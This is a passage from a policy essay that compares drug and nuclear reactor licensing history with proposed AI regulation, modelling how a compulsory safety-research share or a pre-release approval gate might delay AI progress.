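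The record years are also a poor guide to what utilities would have ordered under lighter rules. The first boom began with prices that reactor makers could not sustain. Between December 1962 and mid-1966, manufacturers sold 13 plants on "turnkey" contracts, typically building the whole plant for a fixed price. General Electric charged $132 per kilowatt for Oyster Creek in New Jersey, about the same as for a coal plant, but its costs on such contracts were generally much higher. The company stopped offering fixed prices in 1966. The second boom depended on forecasts of electricity demand that soon proved far too high.

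### Demand for electricity

The General Accounting Office, in *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), gave five main reasons why utilities were cancelling and delaying power plants: slower growth in demand since 1974, difficulty in raising money, slow and uncoordinated regulation, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and construction problems such as shortages of skilled workers. The list doesn't show how much each one mattered, but when each one arose gives some indication.

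Slower growth in electricity demand fits the timing of the decline in reactor orders best. From about 1960 until the early 1970s, electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3 percent. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year. Koomey and Hultman found that this reserve rose to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984. With that much spare capacity, a recovery in reactor orders in the early 1980s was unlikely even without the Three Mile Island accident.

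In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects, citing their worsening finances and lower demand forecasts, according to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Slow licensing and construction made forecasting mistakes more expensive. In an invented example, a utility in 1973 has a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts and wants 20 percent more capacity than its peak. It expects demand to keep growing by 7 percent a year, but demand grows by only 3 percent. The table shows how much capacity it would plan for and how much it would need, depending on how far ahead it must order new plants.

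| Years between order and operation | Capacity planned, at 7% growth (megawatts) | Capacity needed, at 3% growth (megawatts) | Excess (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18,000 | 14,300 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 23,600 | 16,100 | 7,500 |
| 12 | 27,000 | 17,100 | 9,900 |

The utility orders about four large reactors too many if plants take six years, and about ten too many if they take twelve. In practice, it would notice the mistake after a few years and cancel some of the orders, as real utilities did. It would also be more reluctant to order another plant that it might not need twelve years later. Safety rules that lengthened the wait could therefore discourage orders even if they did not raise construction costs.

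Low demand also made projects take longer. Montgomery and Quirk found that utilities had suspended or postponed some plants because of weak demand or trouble raising money. Some of the long lead times of the late 1970s thus resulted from the slump in demand rather than causing the fall in orders.

### Interest rates and coal

Reactors are particularly sensitive to the cost of borrowing because most of their lifetime cost comes before they produce any electricity. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. The peak probably contributed to the many cancellations of 1980–82, but it came too late to explain why orders collapsed in 1975. Utilities were already short of money in 1975 because construction costs and interest payments had risen faster than their income.

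Weak demand gave utilities a reason to build fewer plants of every kind. When they did need a plant, they could choose coal. A reactor costs more to build than a coal plant but less to fuel. Komanoff estimated that a reactor could cost 20 to 40 percent more to build and still produce electricity at the same lifetime cost.

The actual ratio rose from 1.05 for plants finished in 1971 to 1.5 for those finished in 1978. If the rise was steady, the ratio passed 1.2 around 1973 or 1974 and 1.4 around 1976 or 1977. Reactors thus lost their cost advantage around the time utilities stopped ordering them. By the 1980s the ratio was at least 2, far above break-even.

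But a utility ordering a plant in 1975 had to guess what the ratio would be when the plant was finished, and most official forecasts were optimistic. Just before the Three Mile Island accident, the construction company Bechtel was still predicting 1.21. Utilities therefore stopped ordering reactors while the industry still said reactors could compete. They may have trusted their own experience more than the forecasts. In January 1969, according to Montgomery and Quirk, utilities expected the reactors they had ordered in 1968 to cost an average of $156 per kilowatt. By April 1976, the average estimate for those not yet running was $578, although general prices had risen by only about two-thirds.

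Safety rules caused a substantial part of the rise in reactor costs, which helped coal outcompete nuclear power. But new environmental rules also raised the cost of electricity from coal, by up to 8 percent a year from 1971 to 1978, according to an estimate in the National Regulatory Research Institute's *Construction Cost Overruns in Electric Utilities* (1980). Without those rules, nuclear power would have lost its advantage over coal sooner.

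### State commissions and local opposition

State commissions decide how much a utility can charge its customers, which determines whether it can recover the cost of a plant. In the 1970s, commissions barely raised the profits they allowed on new plants while interest rates climbed. The National Regulatory Research Institute, which worked for these commissions, concluded in 1980 that rising costs and the lack of agreement on policy made new reactors "extremely doubtful". It advised commissions to make utilities bear any costs that were clearly unnecessary.

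According to Pielke, sixteen states have also restricted new reactors since the 1970s, for example by requiring voter approval or by banning them until the federal government has a permanent site for nuclear waste. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban because the state had justified it on economic grounds rather than reactor safety, which only the federal government can regulate.

A 1978 federal law opened the electricity market to independent producers. Peter Bradford, whom Koomey and Hultman quote, argues that this stopped reactor construction by shifting the risk of cost overruns from customers to investors. This is a good explanation for the lack of orders in later decades. But independent producers generated less electricity in 1979 than in 1970, and utilities had all but stopped ordering reactors by the time the law passed.

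Local opposition could stop even a finished plant. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island waited 59 months for its construction permit and cost at least five times the first estimate. The state and county governments fought its evacuation plans for years, and the plant closed for good two months after it received a full-power license in April 1989.

To find out how typical such cases were, Aldrich and Berndt (2016), in *Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?*, collected data on 228 communities where utilities tried to build reactors between 1954 and 1996. They compared completed projects with cancelled ones, using data on regulation, the reactor, and the county's population and politics. In a 2014 draft, they concluded that regulation, collective action by residents and the reactor's characteristics best predicted whether a project was completed. The published version lists site characteristics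 instead of collective action, so the evidence for local opposition is less firm than the evidence for regulation.

Even the result for regulation is hard to interpret, because a reactor proposed in 1974 faced more rules than one proposed in 1966 but also weaker demand and higher interest rates. As in the cost regressions, the estimated effect of regulation may include some of the effect of these national changes. Comparing counties is better for explaining why one project survived and another did not than for explaining why utilities everywhere stopped ordering reactors.

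*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) provides some further evidence that politics mattered. It found that state and local political conditions were correlated with costs and construction times for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This makes it less likely that the correlation only reflects a general difficulty in building power plants in certain states.

### What licensing contributed

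Regulators rarely stopped a reactor by refusing it a permit. From 1975 to 1979 they issued 48 construction permits, while utilities ordered only 13 reactors. Of the 124 reactors that utilities cancelled, 42 already had a construction permit. The long wait for a permit may have been decisive for some of the other 82, but it also gave utilities time to see that demand was lower than expected before they had spent much on construction. Faster permits might have led to more half-built plants rather than more finished ones.

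*Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) argues that the main damage came from uncertainty. A utility must spend enormous sums on a plant that it cannot move or use for anything else, so it must trust the government not to change the rules before the plant is finished. In the United States, opponents could go to court and Congress was divided, so the government could not convincingly promise this. In France, opponents had almost no way to challenge reactors in court, and utilities cancelled only two.

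The argument explains why the same rules might deter investment more in one country than in another. But Delmas and Heiman date the American decline from about 1971, and utilities placed nearly 42 percent of all their reactor orders from 1972 to 1974. If utilities had lost confidence in the government by 1971, they probably would not have ordered so many. They may, however, have been slow to realize how much the rules would change. France's success may also owe more to its single state-owned utility than to its weak courts.

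Weaker demand was probably the main reason orders fell suddenly in 1975, because the timing fits and it left utilities with far more capacity than they needed. Regulation probably mattered more afterward. It made reactors more expensive and slower to build, which helped lead utilities to choose other kinds of plant when they needed capacity again. In 1989 the General Accounting Office gave higher costs and strong public opposition as the reasons utilities were not ordering reactors. No study has estimated how many reactors utilities would have ordered under the rules of the 1960s.

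### New reactor designs

The industry settled on the light-water reactor before licensing became strict. Gielecki and Hewlett point out that in the 1950s it was not obvious which type of reactor would work best for power plants. By 1962 the light-water reactor was the most promising for immediate use, while gas-cooled reactors and breeders, which produce more fuel than they use, still needed development. The government then subsidized two large light-water plants, and the turnkey contracts soon followed. The stricter rules of the 1970s cannot have caused this choice, though they may have made it harder to reverse.

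Repeating an existing design seems to have sped up reviews in the 1960s. Dresden 3 in Illinois, identical to a plant already under construction, got its permit in 8 months, compared with 23 for the gas-cooled Fort St. Vrain plant. By 1970 even a repeat design was slow to get through review. The permit for the second reactor at the Hatch plant in Georgia took 29 months, compared with 16 for the first, though the two were essentially identical.

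Gas-cooled reactors were also expensive. A California utility ordered two in 1972 at an expected cost of $606 per kilowatt, about 44 percent more than the average for reactors ordered that year. It had cancelled both by April 1976. Slow reviews may have added to the expected cost, but unfamiliar designs are also expensive for other reasons, such as the lack of experienced suppliers.

It is almost impossible to tell how much licensing held back new reactor designs after 1978, because utilities were not buying existing designs either. Poberejsky and Gex argue that Three Mile Island stifled innovation in nuclear physics. But a shrinking market could have had the same effect, since companies have little reason to develop reactors that nobody plans to buy.

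Today the cost of review could be a particular obstacle for small reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover its costs from the companies it regulates, and Pielke puts the fees for a new reactor at $50–100 million before construction begins. That is well under 1 percent of the cost of the newest American plant, but it would be 5 to 10 percent of the cost of a $1 billion small reactor if the review took as much work.

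### One-step licensing

The combined license, which Congress wrote into law in 1992, was meant to fix the main weakness of the old two-step system. A utility could get permission to build and run a plant before starting construction, and opponents could not reopen settled questions once the plant was finished. The NRC could also approve a design or site in advance. If two-step licensing had been the main obstacle to new reactors, utilities should have started building again.

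They did show interest. Congress added tax credits for new reactors in 2005, and the government offered to pay up to half the cost of seeking approval, as Vondracek (2020), in *Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on New Nuclear in the United States*, describes. By 2010 the NRC was reviewing applications for 25 reactors. Only two of them have come into service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. (A third reactor, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, started in 2016, but its owner had begun building it under the old system.)

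The NRC issued combined licenses in early 2012 for two reactors at Vogtle and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, all using Westinghouse's AP1000 design. According to NucNet's *Plant Operation*, the Vogtle reactors began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, more than 11 and 12 years after they were licensed. They cost about $35 billion. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned the two reactors there in 2017, after spending billions of dollars.

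One-step licensing was supposed to settle the design before construction, but the builders at Vogtle started with incomplete plans and kept changing them. Most suppliers and workers had never built a reactor, and the project had to train about 30,000 people. At times, 40 to 80 percent of components failed their tests. Federal quality rules required the builders to document and correct every fault. According to Pielke, a 2010 study by NRC staff estimated that these rules add 15 to 25 percent to construction costs compared with a risk-based approach. Regulation therefore raised the cost of mistakes that mostly had other causes.

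Taylor, Ford and Reinschmidt (2010), in *The impact of regulatory licensing processes on U.S. civilian nuclear power plant project performance*, had warned that the new system might not prevent overruns. In their computer simulation, public fear of nuclear power could still lead to new rules during construction, and so to higher costs and delays. The simulation shows that this is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is, and the problems at Vogtle were mostly of a different kind.

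These two projects are a harsh test of the reform because they were the first of their design in the country and came after decades in which American companies had built almost no reactors. Earlier regulation may have been partly to blame for that loss of experience. Natural gas had also become cheap, which made any new reactor harder to justify. Still, a license that covered both construction and operation was clearly not enough to revive the industry. Vondracek and a colleague interviewed 15 industry experts and found that the troubles at Vogtle and V.C. Summer had helped deter other utilities from building reactors.

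### The licensing overhaul since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite many of its rules. It set an 18-month limit for deciding applications to build and run new reactors. Pielke puts the average review for a combined license at six years. The order also required the NRC to set clearer limits on when it can require design changes during construction. Congress has not written those limits into law, so a later president could loosen them.

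Faster review would save less money than some estimates imply. Pielke calculates that each extra year of review adds $700 million to the cost of a $10 billion plant, assuming that capital costs 7 percent a year. But this calculation charges interest on the full $10 billion before construction has begun. If the company had spent $500 million before construction, a year's delay would cost $35 million, and cutting the review from six years to 18 months would save about $160 million, or less than 2 percent of the plant's cost. The larger benefit would be that companies would not have to forecast demand as far ahead.

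Limits on design changes could save more by reducing rework. But neither reform would make a reactor as cheap to build as a natural gas plant. A new gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt to build in 2023, while the Energy Information Administration estimates nearly nine times as much for a large reactor, before interest. Reactor fuel is much cheaper, but a company must raise far more money up front. The order also leaves the states' restrictions in place.

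It is too early to judge the overhaul by finished plants, since a large reactor approved in 2026 would take years to build. New permits would be weak evidence of a revival, because utilities in the 1970s and 1980s abandoned dozens of reactors that had them. The evidence would be stronger if companies began major construction with a finished design, and stronger still if they ordered more reactors of the same kind after learning what the first cost.

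## What a compulsory safety share would do to AI progress, in numbers

A simple model can illustrate how much a compulsory safety share might slow AI progress, and allows a comparison with the estimates for drugs.

Suppose a developer has a fixed research budget and spends a fraction s₀ of it on safety. The rest goes to capability research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. A new law then raises the safety share to s₁. Capability research keeps this fraction of its former resources:

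r = (1 − s₁) / (1 − s₀)

The cost multiple is 1/r, because the developer would need a total budget 1/r times as large to do the same capability research as before.

Progress probably slows by less than resources fall. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually express this by raising r to a power:

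rate of progress = r^ε

The rate of progress is relative to what it would have been on the same date without the law, and ε is the elasticity. If ε is 1, the rate falls in proportion to resources. The economist Gan (2026) assumes an elasticity of 0.5 in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, so halving capability research reduces the rate to 71 percent.

### One third of the research budget

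In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This was an appeal rather than a draft law, but it gives a specific number.

If a developer spends 5 percent of its research resources on safety and has to raise that to one third, capability research keeps 0.667/0.95, or 70 percent, of its former resources. The cost multiple is about 1.4. If the elasticity of progress with respect to capability resources is 0.5, progress continues at 84 percent of its former rate.

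The proposal by Bengio and colleagues covers more than most people mean by AI safety, including work on bias, model reliability in unfamiliar situations, and defending society against misuse. A developer that already spends 15 percent of its budget on all of this would lose only 22 percent of its capability resources, and progress would continue at 89 percent of its previous rate. They also describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which implies that some of the remaining money goes to neither safety nor capabilities. The model leaves out this other spending. If a developer could take the extra safety money from it, capability research would lose less.

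### Estimates of the elasticity

The table applies recent values of the elasticity to the same case, in which capability research keeps 70 percent of its resources. Most of these values are assumptions or come from other fields, because there is little direct evidence about AI research.

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | GATE, for money spent on software research | 95% |
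| 0.3 | Gan's lowest value | 90% |
| 0.4 | GATE, for human labor | 87% |
| 0.45 | Greenblatt's model, if only computing power falls | 85% |
| 0.5 | Gan's main assumption | 84% |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for technology in general | 77% |
| 1 | Greenblatt's model, if labor and computing power both fall | 70% |

The lowest value, from the economic model *GATE* (2025), is a poor fit for a safety share. *GATE* multiplies an estimate of about 0.4 for human labor on the chess program Stockfish by 0.35, because extra money does not buy a proportional amount of extra labor. But a mandate would reassign existing researchers and chips, so there is little reason to apply the 0.35. The 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is for technological progress across the whole economy, which may respond differently from AI progress.

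Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Compute here means the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. If a law diverts only compute, the elasticity is 0.45 and progress falls to 85 percent. If it diverts the same share of both staff and compute, the two exponents add up to 1 and progress falls to 70 percent. So a rule that covers the whole research budget could slow progress about twice as much as one that covers only compute.

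This difference should shrink as AI does more of the research. Labor in Greenblatt's model includes the work of AI systems, which run on compute, so a minimum safety share of all research compute would then also reduce the labor available for capability research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the effect of more capable AI on research effort as especially hard to measure, and suggests that developers publish how much they spend on running AI for research.

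An elasticity of about 0.5 seems reasonable for a rule on compute alone, but it is probably higher for a rule on the whole budget. Under the one-third proposal, AI progress would therefore plausibly continue at 70 to 85 percent of its former rate, if the model's other assumptions hold.

### The drug estimates as safety shares

The same formula converts the cost multiples for drugs into safety shares. If a developer spends nothing on safety at first, a cost multiple of M is equivalent to diverting a fraction 1 − 1/M of its research to safety.

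| Estimate for drugs | Cost multiple | Equivalent share of research diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen, rules that companies considered unnecessary | 1.25–1.4 | 20–30% |
| Grabowski and colleagues, lower end | 1.8 | 44% |
| Grabowski and colleagues, upper end | 2.3 | 57% |
| Baily | 3.8 | 74% |

By this measure, the one-third proposal would be a smaller burden than the 1962 amendments. Its cost multiple of 1.4 is below the 1.8 to 2.3 from the comparison with Britain and close to the upper end of Hansen's estimate for the industry.

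This comparison matches the two laws on how much they multiply costs, and it is not a forecast. The drug law set no compulsory safety share, and much of its cost came from testing whether drugs worked. An AI law with the same cost multiple could differ from it in every other way.

The comparison also depends on whether one matches resources or results, and the drug law looks milder in AI terms when one matches resources. The drug multiples already measure lost results. At an elasticity of 0.5, a developer would have to divert 69 to 81 percent of its research before AI progress fell by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

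### Growing budgets and months of delay

Drug companies' research budgets grew severalfold over about a decade. The budgets of leading AI developers have recently grown that much in a year, so a developer can quickly make up for a one-time cut.

Suppose research resources triple every year. A developer whose capability research falls to 70 percent needs resources to grow by a factor of 1.42 to get back to where it was, which takes about four months. After that it reaches each level of resources four months later than it would have without the law. In general, the delay in years is

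ln(1/r) / ln(g)

where g is the factor by which resources grow each year. A cost multiple of 2.3 gives a delay of about nine months when g is 3.

The table uses measured growth rates instead of the tripling. The rates for compute, chips and price come from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The spending figures come from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You.

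| What is growing | Growth per year | Delay from the one-third proposal | Delay from a cost multiple of 1.8 | Delay from a cost multiple of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 2.6 months | 4.4 months | 6.2 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 3.1 months | 5.1 months | 7.2 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 3.9 months | 6.4 months | 9.1 months |
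| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 4.6 months | 7.7 months | 10.9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 10.7 months | 17.7 months | 25.1 months |

The one-third proposal would delay a leading developer today by roughly three or four months. Compute probably grows faster than spending, because each dollar buys more of it every year, which would shorten the delay slightly. The chip sales figure covers the whole industry, including slower-growing companies.

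The last row assumes that spending stops growing and developers gain only from better chips. The same cut would then cause a delay of almost 11 months. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so by this measure growth has already slowed. A safety share would therefore cause more delay if it came into force after the current investment boom.

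The delay is only three or four months, and does not increase every year, because the slowed developer still speeds up as its resources grow. On any given date, it progresses at 84 percent of the speed it would have had without the law, but a few months later it reaches the speed it would otherwise have had on that date.

The eventual delay does not depend on the elasticity. A lower elasticity reduces both the slowdown from losing resources and the speedup from gaining them, so the developer needs just as long to catch up to its former pace.

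The delay builds up over time. Gan's model covers a period of rapid progress that would last 18 months at full speed, with compute quadrupling every year. Halving capability research delays the end of that period by 4.1 months, and the delay would eventually reach 6 months if compute kept growing at that rate. If compute did not grow, the delay would be 7.5 months. Cutting capability research to 70 percent of its full level causes a delay of 2.0 months with compute growth and 3.5 months without it.

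About half of those 2.0 months come from the first six months, when compute is scarcest. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers this a drawback of constant shares. It argues that a slowdown is most useful late, when models are more dangerous but can also do more of the safety research.

### A one-time cut compared with slower growth

All of these delays assume that a mandate lowers capability research once and does not change its growth rate. If the mandate also slowed that growth, the delay would keep increasing. For example, if growth fell from 3 times a year to 2.5 times, the developer would lose about two months every year, or four months after two years and ten months after five. This delay would exceed the one from the one-third proposal within two years.

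A safety share could slow growth by making AI research less profitable, which could lead investors to provide less money. Grabowski and colleagues expected lower returns to have this effect on drug research. But an AI developer might instead raise more money to keep up with rivals, or spend more because better safety research made customers trust its products. The model cannot show which effect would be larger, and the answer matters more in the long run than the exact value of the elasticity.

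### How much developers spend on safety now

The assumed starting share of 5 percent is close to the only recent figure from a leading developer. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Starting from 6 percent barely changes the result, as capability research would keep 71 percent of its resources.

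But this figure covers one company in one week, and Gan notes that it depends on best-effort labels. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its figures would shift if developers agreed to slow down together. The estimate also leaves out staff. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) thought that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. This rough estimate suggests that safety's share of staff is small too.

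The size of a safety share also depends on whether it is measured against all compute or only research compute. In Gan's starting case, a developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Safety gets 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute, so on Gan's split it would be only about 3 percent of the total.

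A fixed amount of compute can also become a smaller share of a company's total as that total grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. If a company's compute triples every year, 20 percent of what it had at the start is less than 1 percent of what it has three years later. A law that set a percentage of current resources would avoid this problem.

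### Taking the resources from customers

The assumption of a fixed research budget could be wrong even in the short run, because developers can also move compute from serving customers to safety. In Gan's model, a developer can raise its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent of all compute by reducing the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so progress does not slow, but customers get worse or less available service.

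The one-third proposal would require a larger shift. A developer that starts with 5 percent of its research on safety would have to increase its total research by 42 percent to keep capability research at its old level. If research originally used half of the developer's compute, its share would rise to 71 percent, and the customers' share would fall from 50 to 29 percent.

Anthropic may not have that much compute to take from customers. Gan reports that, according to the company's accounts, at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. If all the rest were research, a 42 percent increase would bring research alone to 104 percent of the company's compute. The rest also includes free users and internal use, so the true figure is lower, but the company would probably have to cut some capability research or raise more money.

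To keep developers from taking compute for safety research away from customers, AI Futures Project suggests that at least 70 percent of compute go to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Starting from Gan's shares, capability research would fall to a tenth of its former level. With only a 25 percent minimum for safety, and customers keeping their 45 percent, it would fall to 60 percent of its former level. The two requirements together are meant to slow AI down, so their effect is a poor guide to what a safety share would do by itself.

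### Overlapping research and relabeled research

The formula assumes that safety research does nothing to make AI more capable, so it overstates the slowdown. Making a model more reliable, for example, can make it better at difficult tasks. AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent spent on capability research, which would make safety research a fifth as effective as capability research at advancing capabilities. If the same is true under the one-third proposal, capability research keeps the equivalent of 76 percent of its former resources, and progress continues at 87 percent of its former speed instead of 84 percent.

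Overlap also makes cheating easier. Suppose a developer reports a safety share of one third, but half of the added safety work is really capability research. The true safety share is then 19 percent, and progress continues at 92 percent. The law would appear to slow progress only a little because the developer had done much less safety research than it reported.

AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research. It proposes that developers publish the results and most of the code from their compulsory safety work, so a company that hid capability research there would pay for all the compute while its competitors shared the benefits. However, developers might keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which could make the research less useful. The group would therefore start with a minimum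 of about 5 percent, low enough that widespread cheating would do little harm, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent if that worked.

### Developers outside the mandate

The last assumption is that every developer meets the required safety share. Without it, the calculation for a single developer is a poor estimate for the whole industry. If the law exempted one of the leading developers, it could keep advancing at its old pace, and researchers and investors might move to it. The most advanced AI would then arrive almost as soon as it would have without the law, from a developer with no required safety share.

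The same could happen between countries. Gan assumes, following AI Futures Project, that a rival would need about a year to catch up with the leading American developers. A delay of three or four months would use up a quarter to a third of that lead if the rival did not slow down. AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

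## Which lessons from drug and nuclear regulation carry over to AI

A few features made the drug and reactor rules expensive, and most of them would be optional in a rule for AI. The table compares a minimum safety share with an approval gate.

| Feature | Drug or reactor regulation | Minimum safety share | Approval gate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's veto | A refusal could wipe out years of spending | No | Yes |
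| Long trials | Human trials took about six years by 1976 | No | Perhaps, though two current proposals allow up to 30 days |
| Rules changed midway | Utilities had to redo work on half-built reactors | Only if the percentage changes | Likely while testing methods are new |
| Large sunk capital | Nobody could move a reactor or use it for anything else | No | Partly, since a developer can reuse its chips but not a rejected model |
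| Blame for approving but not for delaying | A harmful drug caused a scandal, and a late one rarely did | No | Yes, but less one-sided |
| Foreign competitors under lighter rules | Mattered little, because foreign companies also needed approval to sell in the US | Yes | Yes |

Foreign competition is the only problem in the table that applies to a safety share. All of them could apply to an approval gate, but its design would determine how much each one slowed innovation.

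### How an approval gate would work

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft. It would cover only models trained with computation above some high threshold. Before training a model, a developer would need permission, and would have to predict the model's abilities and show that the agreed security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the regulator accepted the results, the developer could release the model under stated conditions and would have to keep monitoring it.

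This sequence closely resembles the two-step reactor license and has the same weakness, because an AI developer could start an expensive training run before it knew the requirements for release. The reason for it is also similar, since AI is a young technology, as reactors were. *Certified Safe* notes that new abilities can appear unpredictably as models improve, which makes it hard to write every requirement beforehand.

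The developer of a rejected model would lose less than the owner of a rejected reactor. In 2024, *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million and projected that it would reach $1 billion by 2027. Both figures are closer to the cost of developing a drug than to the $35 billion cost of the two new Vogtle reactors. A developer could also add safeguards and reapply, and could use the same chips to train another model.

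The plan's supporters have good reasons to think approval suits AI better than it suits many other products. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so a regulator could examine each one closely. Developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, and requiring approval would give them a reason to share that knowledge. A regulator could also order a recall if a model proved dangerous after release.

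Testing is the weakest part of the plan. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe, and *Certified Safe* cites Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) on this problem. There are also no reliable experiments for showing that a model meets each requirement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) adds that a one-time certificate fails for systems that keep changing.

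AI approval could be slow even if the law set a short deadline, because an official who cannot tell whether a model is safe may keep asking for more evidence. In reactor licensing, the longest delays occurred when regulators could not confidently answer questions about accidents. An AI regulator would start with more such questions.

### Whether approval makes products more trusted

Approval might also help developers by making customers more willing to buy. *Certified Safe* makes this argument briefly, citing work by Carpenter and two colleagues on consumer confidence.

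A hypothetical hospital would pay $100 a month for a reliable AI model and $20 for an unreliable one, but it can't tell them apart. If half of all models are reliable, it might pay $60 for either kind. A developer that spends an extra $30 a month on reliability still gets $60, so it earns $30 less than if it hadn't. If a trusted regulator approved only reliable models, the developer could charge $100, and the $40 increase would more than cover the extra spending.

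The evidence from drugs and medical devices doesn't show that this benefit outweighs the cost of approval. Peltzman found that demand for new drugs was lower after the 1962 amendments, when it should have risen if the amendments had made those drugs more trusted. Part of that drop came from new limits on what companies could claim. When the FDA moved device types to lighter review, more companies entered and patenting rose. But those devices were relatively safe, and customers may care more about official approval when a product could do serious harm.

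The trust argument supports voluntary certification as well as it supports mandatory approval before release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A hospital could then insist on a certified developer without anyone needing the power to block releases.

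Private certifiers can have conflicts of interest. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points to the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis while collecting fees from the banks that sold them. He prefers independent safety standards like those for electrical products, and thinks credible assessments could help companies compare models and insurers judge risk.

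A compulsory gate needs a different justification, which is harm to people other than the developer and its customers. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims will have had no say in the decision to buy the model. Better information for customers does not solve that problem, and neither does a safety share, because it does not limit what a developer releases.

### The case against licensing

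Critics fear that approval rules would slow AI as they slowed drugs and reactors. *Certified Safe* lists keeping the burden low among its five main challenges, and cites *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation* (2021), by Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra, as an example of the complaint that approval stifles innovation.

Opponents of licensing also worry that it would leave too few companies in the market. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive because they would concentrate power. The history of the drug industry partly supports the concern about concentration. Between 1957–61 and 1967–71, the four largest companies' share of new-drug sales doubled, and the number of companies introducing new chemical entities (NCEs) fell by more than half.

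A computation threshold would exempt small developers at first, but might not later. *Certified Safe* cites a model from late 2023 that outperformed the best model of 2021 with one-fortieth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior. As training becomes more efficient, a regulator must either lower the threshold, which would subject smaller companies to the rules, or let capable models go unexamined.

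Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, accepts that AI is risky, as drugs and aviation are. He says the harder question is where the risk arises and whether a proposed rule targets that point. AI differs from drugs here because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and no regulator could test them all. A company applies to sell a drug for a particular condition, so the FDA can weigh its benefits against its harms in those patients. Requiring approval before an AI model's release could still work if the tests covered only a few catastrophic abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and ordinary uses were left to existing law.

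Foreign competition matters more for AI than it did for drugs or reactors. A French reactor could not take customers from an American utility, and foreign drug companies needed the same FDA approval to sell in the United States. An American approval requirement for AI could cover foreign models sold in the United States, but it would not slow their development or their sales elsewhere. If American developers lead by about a year, as Gan assumes, a 30-day review would use up about a twelfth of that lead. Supporters make the good point that a rival who steals a model gets it without paying to train it. The security checks that *Certified Safe* wants before training could therefore preserve more of the lead than the review would use up.

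### Improvised licensing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government began to control the release of AI models without a licensing law. The table shows the main steps.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removes them from public access |
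| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes the voluntary framework but does not publish it |

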